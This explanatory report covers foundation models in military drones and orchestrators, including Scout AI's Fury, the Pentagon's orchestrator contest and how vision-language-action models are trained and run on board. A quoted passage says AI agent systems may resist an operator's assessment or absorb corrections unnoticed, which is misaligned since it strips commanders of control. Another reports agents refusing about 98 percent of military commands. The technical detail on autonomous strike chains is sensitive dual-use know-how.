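# Foundation models for unmanned military systems and the risks of general-purpose AI in lethal use

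## What a general-purpose model adds to an unmanned vehicle

An unmanned system is a vehicle with no crew aboard, steered by software or by a remote human operator. The term covers small quadcopters, aircraft the size of a fighter jet, ground robots, boats and spacecraft, some of them armed. Until recently, nearly all of them either had a remote pilot or ran software that handled a single function, such as holding a course. By 2025, defence companies had begun to adapt foundation models for use in these vehicles. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

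Armed forces also use foundation models at headquarters. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites a US intelligence official on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. The official said computer vision took Maven's users from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude took them to 5,000. Maven's output goes to a staff officer, who may reject it, though an officer with thousands of targets to get through may be a weak check on a bad recommendation. A model that commands or drives vehicles instead sends its output to machines, for example by giving a drone a search area or steering a truck. When the model is driving, no one checks its output before the vehicle acts on it.

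### The stages of an attack

An attack has five stages: finding an object, identifying it, deciding whether to attack it, striking it and assessing the damage. Machines took over parts of this sequence long before foundation models existed.

The land mine is the crudest case. Pressure on a plate replaces finding a target, identifying it and deciding to attack, and the soldier who laid the mine may be miles away or dead when it goes off. With a heat-seeking missile, the pilot finds the enemy aircraft, identifies it and decides to fire, and the missile only steers itself towards the heat of the engine. Close-in weapon systems on warships detect an incoming missile and shoot at it faster than a sailor could, while a human supervises. Loitering munitions circle over an area and wait for a target, and some attack a radar or an armoured vehicle without human approval.

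Some unmanned systems are autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes them by what triggers the strike. In an autonomous weapon, the trigger is a match between sensor readings and a stored "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know in advance what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Mines, close-in weapon systems and certain loitering munitions fit this definition, but a missile locked on to a target that a human picked does not. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. According to the ICRC, militaries have mostly limited such weapons, apart from mines, to targets like missiles, radars and warships,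 in places without civilians and with an operator who can intervene.

At least one newer weapon may no longer have those limits. Ukrainian specialists who examined Russia's V2U drone found no parts that would let an operator control it, but enough computing power to run software for perception and decisions. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, concludes from this and from the drone's behaviour in combat that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and that civilians have died or suffered injuries as a result. The evidence comes from one side in the war. The lack of a radio link shows that nobody steers the drone in flight, but not that it picks its own targets, which the study infers from observed behaviour. Steckler, writing in August 2026, contradicts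 the study by stating that every unmanned system in the war needs at least one human pilot.

### Who approves, and who steers

The usual terms for the human role refer to the decision to attack. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack. A human "on the loop" supervises a weapon that can attack by itself, and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds "human out of the loop" for weapons that need no further intervention, which is also how US policy defines an autonomous weapon.

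None of these terms describes how the vehicle moves. Neros Technologies, a California company, says its small attack drone, the Archer AI, can fly itself to a target the operator has selected, even without a radio link. The operator finds and identifies the target and decides to attack, and the drone flies the last stretch itself, so it is autonomous in movement but not in attack. Such drones are no longer rare. Military Times reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros after the company did well in a procurement contest. Researchers have long distinguished between these two kinds of autonomy. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats "autonomy for mobility" and "autonomy for targeting" separately.

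The separation is less clear in the last kilometre. After a human approves an attack on a tank, jamming may cut the link to the drone. If a bus then pulls up beside the tank, nobody can call the drone off.

### Models that see, answer and steer

Developers designed and trained older AI models for one job each, such as recognising images. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University, general-purpose language models became possible with the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A defence company can take an existing foundation model, called the base model, and train it further on military material. Some base models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the parameters and run or alter the model without its maker's involvement.

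Two types of model matter most for vehicles. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. For example, an operator could give it a frame from a drone's camera and ask whether the truck on the road has already burnt out. The vehicle needs other software to turn the answer into motion. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes video of the robot's surroundings and a line of text and outputs instructions that the robot can execute (Flaherty, *Swarm control*), without first producing a text answer.

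An orchestrator, one level higher, is software that turns one human order into coordinated tasks for several unmanned vehicles. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million in prizes for such software, which it described as a layer that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" (DIU, 2026). In military doctrine, commander's intent means the purpose, limits and priorities of an order, which subordinates follow when the plan no longer fits. An orchestrator would also have to follow the rules of engagement, a military's orders on when and against whom force may be used.

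On-board computing means running the model on the vehicle itself, so that the model still works if links to a data centre are jammed or absent.

### Narrow autonomy and general models

Narrow autonomy is software built and tested for one function, such as following a route or homing on a target chosen by a human. Most of the AI on drones in Ukraine is narrow. One example is a kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR System, a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* cites the company as saying that the kit recognises a fixed set of objects, including infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks, and locks on from one kilometre away. A general model differs from such a kit in four ways.

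A general-purpose model lets an unmanned vehicle accept orders written as sentences, whereas a route-follower accepts waypoints and a homing kit accepts a target. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* contrasts typing "move forward 10 meters" with telling the machine to "find the red vehicle". The general in charge of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group wants troops to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, as they already do with people, instead of clicking through menus. But a language model will usually produce a plan for almost any order, including one it has misunderstood, while narrow software rejects an order it cannot parse.

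**How developers specify behaviour.** In a conventional system, engineers write the rules, such as trying the next waypoint if the path is blocked or returning if the battery is low. A general model's behaviour comes mostly from training, and the order it receives supplies the rest. *Scout AI Awarded Army UxS Autonomy Contract* (ASDNews, 2025), a company announcement, calls one such driving system "fully learned" and contrasts it with "hand-engineered" predecessors. The difference is a little less sharp than that, because the ZIR kit also contains a model trained to recognise objects such as tanks. But ordinary code determines what the kit does after recognising one, whereas in a general model training also shapes the choice of what to do.

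**Replanning.** Conventional software can change a plan only in ways its programmers foresaw. A general-purpose model can, in principle, make a new plan, such as sending a second drone to look behind a building when the first sees nothing. Scout AI (2026), the California start-up behind the "fully learned" system, claims that its Fury orchestrator does this with a mixed fleet. Independent assessments are more sceptical. Steckler finds that systems that combine images with language-based reasoning "remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations". GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, judges in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* that large general-purpose models can make complex decisions in context but have not yet performed reliably under variable conditions, and are too slow for many fast drone tasks.

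**Predictability.** Testers of a homing kit can vary the light, range, angle and type of vehicle, and measure how often it misses. Nobody can list every sentence an officer might say to a general model, let alone every scene in which he might say it. Examining the model's workings helps little, because a trained network is often a "black box" whose outputs people struggle to predict or explain, according to the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who thinks the United States has to adopt AI to stay competitive, still says it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably.

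Narrow systems fail too. US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The cause was distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Supporters of general models hope that broader training will help in such cases, because a model with more knowledge of the world might flag a moving box as suspicious or tell a wrecked vehicle from a working one. The disagreement is partly about which failures are worse. Testers can map a narrow system's failures in advance, although some are stupid, while a general model may fail less often but in ways that are harder to foresee.

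### Why militaries want it, and why critics object

Much of the demand comes from the number of operators that drones require. If each drone needs a pilot, and often a crew, a hundred drones in the air need at least a hundred trained people on the ground. Ukraine, which built nearly two million drones in 2024, accepts that ratio. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that American commanders cannot spare the troops for it. Britain has the same concern. Mediafax's *Noul război* describes an eight-week trial in which the British army and its partners flew eight drones as one group. The aim is for a single operator to state the goal while software divides the tasks among the drones.

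Controlling a group of vehicles does not in itself require a foundation model. The US Navy was running events with several robots more than a decade ago, though one used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another used choreographed manoeuvres. A general model might add the ability to handle vehicles from different makers under orders that no one scripted. It is not yet publicly known whether one person can direct such a fleet. In November 2026 the Pentagon said that its orchestrator programme had advanced and that it would publish the results of the contest on completion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

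The other reason to automate the final approach is jamming, which drowns out the radio signals between drone and pilot. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a remotely piloted drone loses contact with its pilot just before it arrives. If the operator confirms the target from a kilometre away and software flies the rest of the way, the jammer loses much of its effect. The TFL-1, a Ukrainian module that Defense One (2026) describes, works this way. CSIS estimates that such guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, not a controlled trial. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without it, so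 the gain depends a good deal on the pilot's skill.

This is strong evidence for autonomy in flight but rather weak evidence for general models, because the software behind those figures is narrow, small and cheap. Some units also get around jamming without AI, by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. The case for a general model has to rest on the earlier stages: searching an area, recognising that the situation has changed, and choosing what to do when no pilot can answer. At those stages, jamming is partly an argument against general models, because GovAI expects the most sophisticated ones to need computing power from outside the drone, and the enemy can jam that link. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on board most drones for at least one to three years.

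Governments also make a humanitarian argument. The US government said in a 2018 white paper that automated identification and tracking can help weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians.

Critics object above all to handing over the decision to attack. The ICRC argues that the law of war requires judgements about a particular attack at a particular moment, which users cannot make without knowing what the weapon will strike, and that a machine that matches profiles puts soldiers who have surrendered or been wounded in greater danger. It doubts that courts could hold anyone responsible for a wrongful strike, regards leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software as dehumanising even when the strike is accurate, and warns of escalation too fast for people to control. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI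 Research* (2024), AI researchers also object to the goal of removing humans from the battlefield en masse. They see it as a source of instability between states, though for Ukraine, outnumbered by Russia, it is a matter of survival. Most of these objections apply equally to mines, but a general-purpose model makes them harder to answer. Older weapons were tolerable, where they were, because of tight limits on their targets and locations, and a machine that accepts any order in any setting is attractive because it does without those limits.

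## Turning a commander's order into tasks for a mixed fleet

A quadcopter from one manufacturer and a robot truck from another run different software, and neither can act on an order like "watch the bridge". Usually each vehicle's operator hears the order, works out what the vehicle should do and steers it accordingly. An orchestrator has to do this for all the vehicles at once.

Research on talking to robots predates current language models. Strachan's *Team Players* describes the US Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, which used statistical classifiers to infer what a soldier meant. These classifiers sort each utterance into one of a fixed set of categories, so a robot that depends on them can carry out only the kinds of instructions its designers included. Other research systems, such as the University of Florida's Word2Wave, use trained language models to turn instructions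 into mission plans for underwater vehicles. Defence companies now want software that accepts nearly any order and divides it among different kinds of vehicles.

### From a sentence to machine commands

Scout AI's Fury orchestrator is a useful example because the company has described most of the process. In a demonstration Scout AI made public in February 2026, Fury directed a ground vehicle and several drones. The published order was to destroy the blue truck 500 metres east of the airfield and send confirmation.

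The commander can type such an order or speak it. If he speaks, speech recognition software has to get his words right over the noise of engines and gunfire. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* rates voice control as probably the hardest part of what the Pentagon wants, since it still lags behind text. Voice control would still be useful to soldiers, who in a fight need their hands for a weapon and their eyes for their surroundings. Primordial Labs, a company in New Haven, says it has tested voice-operated drones in the field for Army special operators.

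The model then interprets the text. The order contains an action (destroy), an object (the blue truck), a place relative to a landmark, and a request for a report. The model has to find the airfield on a map, measure 500 metres from it and mark an area to search. It also has to fill in whatever the commander left out, such as how many drones to send and how long to keep looking.

The planner then divides the order into tasks: search the area, check whether a vehicle matches the description, strike it, look at the result and report. The tasks depend on one another. The strike can't happen until the vehicle has been identified, and if the attacking drone destroys itself, the planner must hold back another one to film the damage.

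Each task then needs a vehicle. Robotics researchers often treat this as an optimisation problem, in which every pairing of a vehicle with a task has a score, such as flying time, and the software looks for the lowest total. Suppose drone A can reach the search area in two minutes and a position for relaying radio signals in three, while drone B needs three minutes and eight. Sending B to search and A to relay takes six minutes of flying in total, while the reverse takes ten, even though A is nearer the search area. For a small fleet, conventional code is certain to find the best combination. A language model is not, but it can take account of information that nobody turned into a number, such as a maintenance note about a scratched lens.

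According to the technology news site TechSpot, in Scout AI's demonstration a model with more than 100 billion parameters made the plan and delegated the work to models of around 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, a common storage format, the planner takes up about 200 gigabytes and each vehicle's model about 20. The planner's size is a strong reason to keep it off the drones, but they then need a link to it whenever the plan has to change.

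Scout AI says Fury submits its plan to the commander for approval before executing it. Fury then has to express each task in a form the vehicle accepts. Every vehicle has an application programming interface (API), a defined set of commands that other software can send it. Fury reads the vehicle's documentation and writes the commands in JSON, a text format with labelled fields. "Look at the area east of the airfield" might become a record with a command name, latitude, longitude and altitude. Engineers normally write a separate adapter for each type of vehicle, but Scout AI claims Fury makes this unnecessary without any change to the vehicle's own software. The company also says Fury gives each vehicle its tasks in natural language. Both descriptions could be true if vehicles that carry one of Scout AI's models receive sentences and the others receive JSON.

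Ordinary code can check whether such a record is complete and whether the altitude is within the permitted range. Catching a command that is valid but wrong is much harder. If one drone's manual gives altitudes in feet and the model assumes metres, an instruction to fly at 100 would pass every automatic format check but send the drone to about 30 metres instead of 100.

The orchestrator monitors the vehicles as they move, combining their positions, status and video with data from the command system into one live picture. In the demonstration, when one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and changed their tasks. The mission ended with a damage assessment. According to NextGen Defense, Fury also produces a report after the mission for the commander to review.

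### What the demonstration established

TechSpot reports that Scout AI's system located a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. Scout AI says it filmed the demonstration during live operations in central California, on real hardware, without scripted control, manual operation or computer-generated images. If so, the whole process, from a one-sentence order to the destruction of a vehicle, has worked at least once outside a simulation.

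But these are the company's own claims, and no independent tester has publicly confirmed them. It would help to know how many attempts Scout AI made, how many other vehicles were in the area and whether the system had practised the same order on the same ground. Scout AI probably has much of this information because, according to Flaherty, its engineers store spoken notes from field tests and synchronise them with the video and vehicle data.

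Even if every claim is accurate, one success is weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails nineteen times out of twenty could still succeed on a single attempt. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system succeeds in at least 95 percent of cases, a tester would need 59 successes in a row, under conditions like those of actual use.

It is also unclear what the human decided. Scout AI says that Fury kept a human operator "in the loop for supervision", which could mean in the loop or only on the loop. The company says that the commander approves the plan at the start, but at that point no drone has found the truck, so a commander could approve the plan without ever approving the attack on the particular vehicle that the drone hits. TechSpot's description of a system that "autonomously located and destroyed a target" is consistent with that.

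Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded Scout AI in 2024, and its investors include Booz Allen Ventures and Draper Associates. The company has since raised $100 million to build Fury, and it holds an $11 million Pentagon contract for a command-and-control orchestrator called Ox. Breaking Defense reports that Scout AI also shares $15.5 million from the Army with two competitors, Forterra and Overland AI, to make Infantry Support Vehicles drive themselves. The Army planned to have soldiers evaluate those prototypes in May 2026 to learn how reliable commercial autonomy is. That evaluation concerns driving, so even a good result would be little evidence that Fury interprets orders correctly.

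### Where interpretation breaks

The order about the blue truck can be read in several ways because it doesn't specify which part of the airfield to measure from. If the runway is two kilometres long and runs from west to east, a spot 500 metres east of its centre is still on the runway, but a spot 500 metres east of its eastern end is a kilometre further on. A human pilot who was unsure would ask. Language models "tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions", as Strachan puts it, and small differences in phrasing can change how they interpret an order. If the plan appears on a map, the commander has a fair chance of catching a wrong location before anything takes off.

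He has no such chance with an ambiguity that appears later. Suppose the commander wrote "the blue truck" because he knew of only one, but the drone finds two. The orchestrator could ask him which he meant, pick the truck closer to the 500-metre mark, or treat both as targets. Only the first option is safe, and it requires a working link and a model that detects the ambiguity. A blue truck and a grey one may also look much the same at dusk or under a layer of dust, and according to New Atlas, Fury relies mainly on simple cameras instead of radar or lidar.

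Other errors come from limits that nobody stated. The order does not tell the drones to hold off if people are unloading the truck, or if it has stopped next to a clinic. A trained soldier would know those limits from the rules of engagement and ordinary judgement. Strachan points out that language models have no inherent understanding of international law, rules of engagement or the thresholds at which a conflict escalates, and he concludes that commanders must spell out any authority they delegate and be able to take it back. Scout AI says that Fury enforces constraints on timing, priorities and "operational authorities" across the fleet. Such constraints can prevent many errors if someone thought of them and entered them beforehand.

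Information also goes out of date. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in a minute. Two minutes after the last sighting it could be anywhere within a kilometre, an area of about three square kilometres, and after four minutes the area is four times as large. A planner that relies on the old position will send the drone to the wrong place, where it may find a different blue truck. One remedy is to record the time of every sighting and require a new sighting before a strike, but this delays the strike and exposes the drone for longer.

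Lost links make all of these problems harder to repair. Guidance that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) gave to companies, quoted by Breaking Defense, requires an orchestrator to work with intermittent connections and says it may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. The orchestrator must also show operators which vehicles they can actually reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". If a drone loses contact but its icon stays on the screen, an officer who cancels the mission may wrongly believe that he has stopped the drone. If the cancellation reaches only two of three drones, the fleet will be following two different plans.

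Some researchers argue that such failures are a new kind of failure. "A waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction," they write in a passage that Defense One (2026) quotes, but a system built from AI agents can. They add that such a system may absorb a correction or resist an operator's assessment, and that armed forces have no procedures for noticing when this happens. The operator of a waypoint-following drone can also misinterpret an order and enter the wrong waypoint. But the waypoint stays on record, so an investigator can trace the mistake more easily than one made inside a model.

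A model can also refuse an order. Agents derived from the best-known language models rejected military commands about 98 percent of the time, according to a paper co-written by Saltsman, a researcher interviewed by Defense One. An orchestrator that rejects nearly every order is useless to an army, which gives defence companies a reason to train their own models. They then have to decide which refusals to keep, because a model that never refuses will also carry out orders that a careful officer would have questioned.

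### The arithmetic of chained steps

The process has eight steps: receiving the order, interpreting it, dividing it into tasks, assigning them, translating them into commands, monitoring, replanning and reporting. Suppose that each step goes right 95 percent of the time and that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. All eight steps would then go right about 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸), so about one mission in three would contain at least one error.

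| Success rate of each step | Success rate of all eight steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.4% | 95% |

The 95 percent success rate for each step is hypothetical, and real errors are seldom independent. If all the failures fell on the same missions, because fog or noise upset every step at once, 95 percent of missions would still succeed. If no two failures fell on the same mission, the eight steps would together cause 40 percent of missions to fail, and only 60 percent would succeed. Independent errors give a success rate of about 66 percent, near the bottom of that range, so assuming independence is fairly pessimistic for a system whose steps do succeed 95 percent of the time.

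If checks between the steps, by the commander and by automatic tests, caught and repaired half the errors at each step, the success rate per step would rise to 97.5 percent and the rate for the whole chain to 82 percent. Supporters of orchestrators can also point out that the present arrangement is a chain, in which an officer briefs several pilots over a bad radio and some of them misinterpret the order. Only measured error rates for both arrangements would show which is better.

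The calculation also counts all errors equally, although some do more harm than others. A botched report wastes someone's time, but after a misread order the remaining steps may run without error, so that the drones find the wrong truck, destroy it and report that the mission succeeded.

### The Pentagon's contest

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which DIU launched on 13 January 2026 with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, could supply some of the missing measurements. Companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready to start testing within ten days. Testing was to run for six months in a series of "sprints" with increasingly difficult problems. Companies that failed to complete a sprint would be eliminated, and none could join after the first one. DIU expected to make several awards totaling up to $100 million and promised that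 companies that performed well would move straight into follow-on contracts.

The software had to work with any make of vehicle and respond to common military orders. DIU's example orders vary widely in difficulty. One, to place craft one to five in a diagonal formation, is close to a menu option. Another is to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a certain line, which leaves the software to determine what counts as a threat. A third, which Strachan cites, is to shadow a vessel at 20 kilometres while avoiding exposure to radar.

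The later stages of the contest include acquiring targets and finally engaging them, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. This worried several Pentagon officials, who said that generative AI should only translate commands and should not control how the drones behave.

It is hard to say where translation ends and planning begins. A formation order translates almost word for word into positions, but "Shadow that vessel and avoid radar" requires someone or something to choose a route, and another if the vessel turns. If a language model may only translate, it can pass on the goal and the limits in a structured form, and conventional planning software must work out the rest. Testers could check such a system more easily, but it would lose much of the flexibility that armed forces want from a general model. Scout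 AI instead lets its model make the plan.

The contestants also differ on this. OpenAI's technology entered the contest through partner companies, and its role is limited to functions such as voice control, a limit OpenAI set itself. SpaceX and xAI are reportedly collaborating on the entire project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google submitted a successful proposal but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

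ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators had tested the entries live by the Pentagon's update of 19 November 2026, and had considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different unmanned systems. In the update, the Pentagon named no winner and gave no figures. The competition was planned for six months and was still unfinished after ten. The delay may have an ordinary bureaucratic cause and is not evidence that the software failed.

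The number of vehicles that need coordinating is growing. The Pentagon's office for unmanned systems sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 unmanned boats and underwater vehicles to US Central Command in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). The Pentagon also plans to have a separate Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027.

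*How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Military Times, 2026) describes an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers ran a simulated formation for two weeks against a human-controlled opposing force. The formation had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and a shared supply of "launched effects", which are small drones released from other vehicles. The soldiers coordinated well, and the workload they reported stayed stable as the missions became more complex. This gives some support to the view that people can manage mixed teams of machines, although the study used 13 soldiers and the Pentagon hopes to need only one.

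### NODA AI's contract

The Pentagon bought an orchestrator without waiting for the contest to end. NODA AI (2026), a company in Austin, Texas, founded by Marine Corps veterans and AI specialists, announced on 17 August that it had won a $100 million contract to expand its software across the armed forces. The sum equals the challenge's maximum prize money, but NODA AI does not call the contract a prize or link it to the challenge. The Pentagon had still not published any results from the challenge three months after the announcement.

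NODA AI's orchestrator, URZA, interprets the commander's intent and tracks what the available weapons, reconnaissance vehicles and non-explosive systems can do. A second program works out which effects the crewed and unmanned units should produce together. The company says its network already includes LUCAS, an expendable American strike drone. As with Scout AI, this description comes from the seller. A contract of this size shows that the Pentagon takes the product seriously, but not how well it performs.

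Two of NODA AI's claims are difficult to reconcile. The company says that missions continue in line with the commander's intent when communications degrade, even if the network fails altogether. It also says that the vehicles need no changes to their hardware or software. But an unmodified drone that has lost its link has only its maker's software and the instructions it received before the link failed. Those instructions can cover foreseen cases, for example by telling the drone to return home if the target has gone. In any other case the drone would need a new plan, which URZA could not send until the link came back.

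## How the model that drives the vehicle works and is trained

An order to a single vehicle, such as "drive to the tree line and watch the road", does not specify how far to turn the wheels, when to brake, or which side of a ditch to take. In Scout AI's system, Fury handles these details. New Atlas describes Fury as a family of vision-language-action models (VLAs). Defence companies publish little about how such models work. Civilian laboratories that build them for robot arms and drones publish much more, and most of the principles apply equally to an army truck.

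### From images and words to an action

Roboticists call the rule that picks a robot's next action its policy. A VLA is a policy π(a | o, l), which gives the probability of each action *a* given the observation *o* and the instruction *l*. For a truck, *o* could be the latest camera images and the speed, *l* could be the sentence "follow the track to the barn", and *a* could be a steering angle and a throttle setting. If a fallen tree blocks the track, a good policy might assign 60 percent probability to steering left, 39 percent to steering right and 1 percent to driving straight on.

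Developers differ in what they include in the observation. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, uses up to four cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. *VLA-AN* (2025), for drones, uses a colour image and a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance. The policy has no information beyond the observation and the instruction. If an officer reports over the radio that there is a mine on the track and nobody adds this to the instruction, the model will drive as if the mine did not exist.

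The model first converts images and text into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Software splits the text into words and parts of words and looks up a list of numbers for each. A vision encoder cuts each image into small squares and computes a list of numbers for each square. Ai and colleagues shrink every image to 448 by 448 pixels. If the squares are 14 by 14 pixels, a common size, each image contains 1,024 of them. Four cameras with six frames each would produce almost 25,000 squares, so the encoder compresses the six frames from each camera into as many tokens as it would use for a single frame.

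The tokens then pass through a transformer, whose layers let each token draw on information from the others. The network can then link the word "barn" to the squares that show a barn. It can do this before it has controlled a robot, because developers start from a VLM already trained on large amounts of images and text. π0.7, for example, starts from Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters.

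### Two ways to produce a movement

A language model can produce movements if they are treated as text. Suppose a truck's front wheels can turn from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right. Engineers can divide that range into 256 steps of about a quarter of a degree and give each step its own token. The model then outputs a steering angle the same way it outputs a word. It is also trained the same way, by raising the probability of the token that matches what a human driver did.

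Probabilities matter because there is often more than one good action. If half the drivers in the training data passed the fallen tree on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs the average would steer into it. A model that assigns probabilities to tokens can give each side a probability of one half and then choose one.

The drawback is that this approach is slow. A robot arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven numbers for each step of a movement. At 50 steps a second, a one-second movement takes 350 tokens, which the model generates one after another. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a method called FAST, which reduces the number of tokens by compressing the whole movement before converting it, often by describing it as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. A smooth movement consists mostly of slow oscillations, so a few numbers are enough to describe it.

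The alternative is to generate all the steps of a short movement, called an action chunk, at the same time. Models of this kind start from random numbers and refine them into a movement, and *ActionCache* (2026) notes that many recent VLAs use a version called flow matching. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFlyV2*, train a drone model this way. During training, they mix the correct action a\* with random noise z:

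x = τz + (1 − τ)a\*

The number τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 1, x is pure noise, and at τ = 0 it is the correct action. The network receives x, τ, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference z − a\*. In use, it starts from new noise and subtracts the difference it predicts. If the correct steering angle is 10 degrees and the random starting value is −6, the difference is −16, and subtracting −16 from −6 gives 10.

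The prediction is never exact, so it usually helps to take several smaller steps and predict again after each one. In the simplest version of Liu and colleagues' model, taking two steps instead of one raised the success rate in simulated flights from 50 to 56 percent. π0.7 takes five steps to generate a chunk of 50 actions. Flow matching can also handle the fallen tree, because some random starting values lead to the left and others to the right. But the same truck, given the same images, may then steer left on one run and right on the next, so a tester who watches it pass the tree once sees only one of the things it might do.

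Some models use both methods. The large part of π0.7 learns to predict FAST tokens, while a smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", generates the movements by flow matching. GR00T, another robot model, has a similar division. *Beyond Data Scaling* describes its VLM as a slow reasoning module and its action network as a fast motor module.

### Fitting the model on the vehicle

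The 10-billion-parameter models on Scout AI's vehicles take up about 20 gigabytes each at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces a model to 5 gigabytes but can make it less accurate, so developers have to test it again.

The model's size also limits how fast it can generate tokens, because a processor normally has to read all of the parameters from memory for each one. If the vehicle's computer can read 200 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most 10 tokens a second with the 20-gigabyte version and 40 with the 5-gigabyte version. If an action takes 20 tokens, the smaller version can make at most two decisions a second, and a truck travelling at 10 metres a second covers at least five metres between them.

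Flow matching eases this limit because only the small action expert has to run repeatedly. On the same computer, at 16 bits, reading the four billion parameters of π0.7's large part would take 40 milliseconds, and reading the action expert five times would take another 43. That allows about 12 chunks a second. If the large part had to generate 350 tokens instead, one second of movement would take 14 seconds to compute. These are best-case figures because they leave out the time the processor spends on calculations.

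Measured times are longer. *Fly as Instructed* (2026) compares several models for flying drones on a workstation graphics card, which few drones could carry or power. A model with 7.5 billion parameters took 210 milliseconds per decision, and one with 0.8 billion took 92. A third, with 9.2 billion, also generates video and took more than six seconds. At 20 metres a second, a drone flies about four metres in 210 milliseconds and 120 metres in six seconds.

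Liu and colleagues made their model small enough to run on board the drone. It has one billion parameters and runs on an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX, a compact computer that they mounted on a DJI quadcopter. The model outputs a set of 12 waypoints ten times a second. None of the four rival models they tested could run on that computer. They reduced the computation partly by replacing old camera images with short summaries of what the drone had done and seen, which cut the input from 446 tokens to at most 218.

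On five tests of understanding aerial images, the small model did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Liu and colleagues had trained it for exactly those kinds of questions, and it may not match GPT-5.5 on other tasks. The result is therefore consistent with GovAI's view that the most capable models are still too large for most drones.

Chunks also help to hide the delay, because the computer can work on the next chunk while the vehicle carries out the current one. Ai and colleagues train π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. But the robot acts on old images for a while. It carries out 15 or 25 steps of each chunk, which takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on most of their robots. In half a second, a truck moving at 10 metres a second travels five metres on a plan made before the latest images arrived. This is usually harmless on an empty track but can be dangerous if someone runs out from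 behind a wall.

### Which parts stay deterministic

A VLA that makes ten decisions a second is too slow to keep a quadcopter level, because a gust could tip the drone over between decisions. The model therefore sets targets, and conventional flight-control software adjusts the motors to reach them, typically hundreds of times a second.

This lower layer is usually deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. In Ai and colleagues' robots, it is a proportional-derivative controller, a short formula that computes each motor command from the gap between a joint's actual and intended positions and how quickly that gap is changing. In Liu and colleagues' drone, the flight controller stabilises the aircraft and follows the waypoints. Scout AI says that Fury also leaves a vehicle's flight controller and driving software unmodified. However, Jacobs says the company's agents send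 commands to "flight control AI" in the machines, so part of the lower layer may also be a trained model.

A deterministic controller is easier to test, but it does not improve the model's decisions. If the model puts a waypoint on the far side of a wall, the controller will fly the drone into the wall. Engineers can add fixed rules that override the model, such as a maximum speed, a forbidden area or an automatic stop when a sensor detects an obstacle. These rules work for anything a sensor can measure directly, such as the vehicle's coordinates, but a rule against driving close to civilians depends on recognising civilians, which again requires a trained model.

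### From base model to driver

Training a military VLA starts with a base model. According to Jacobs, Scout AI's chief executive told Wired that the company retrains foundation models from the largest technology companies to plan missions and interpret sensor data.

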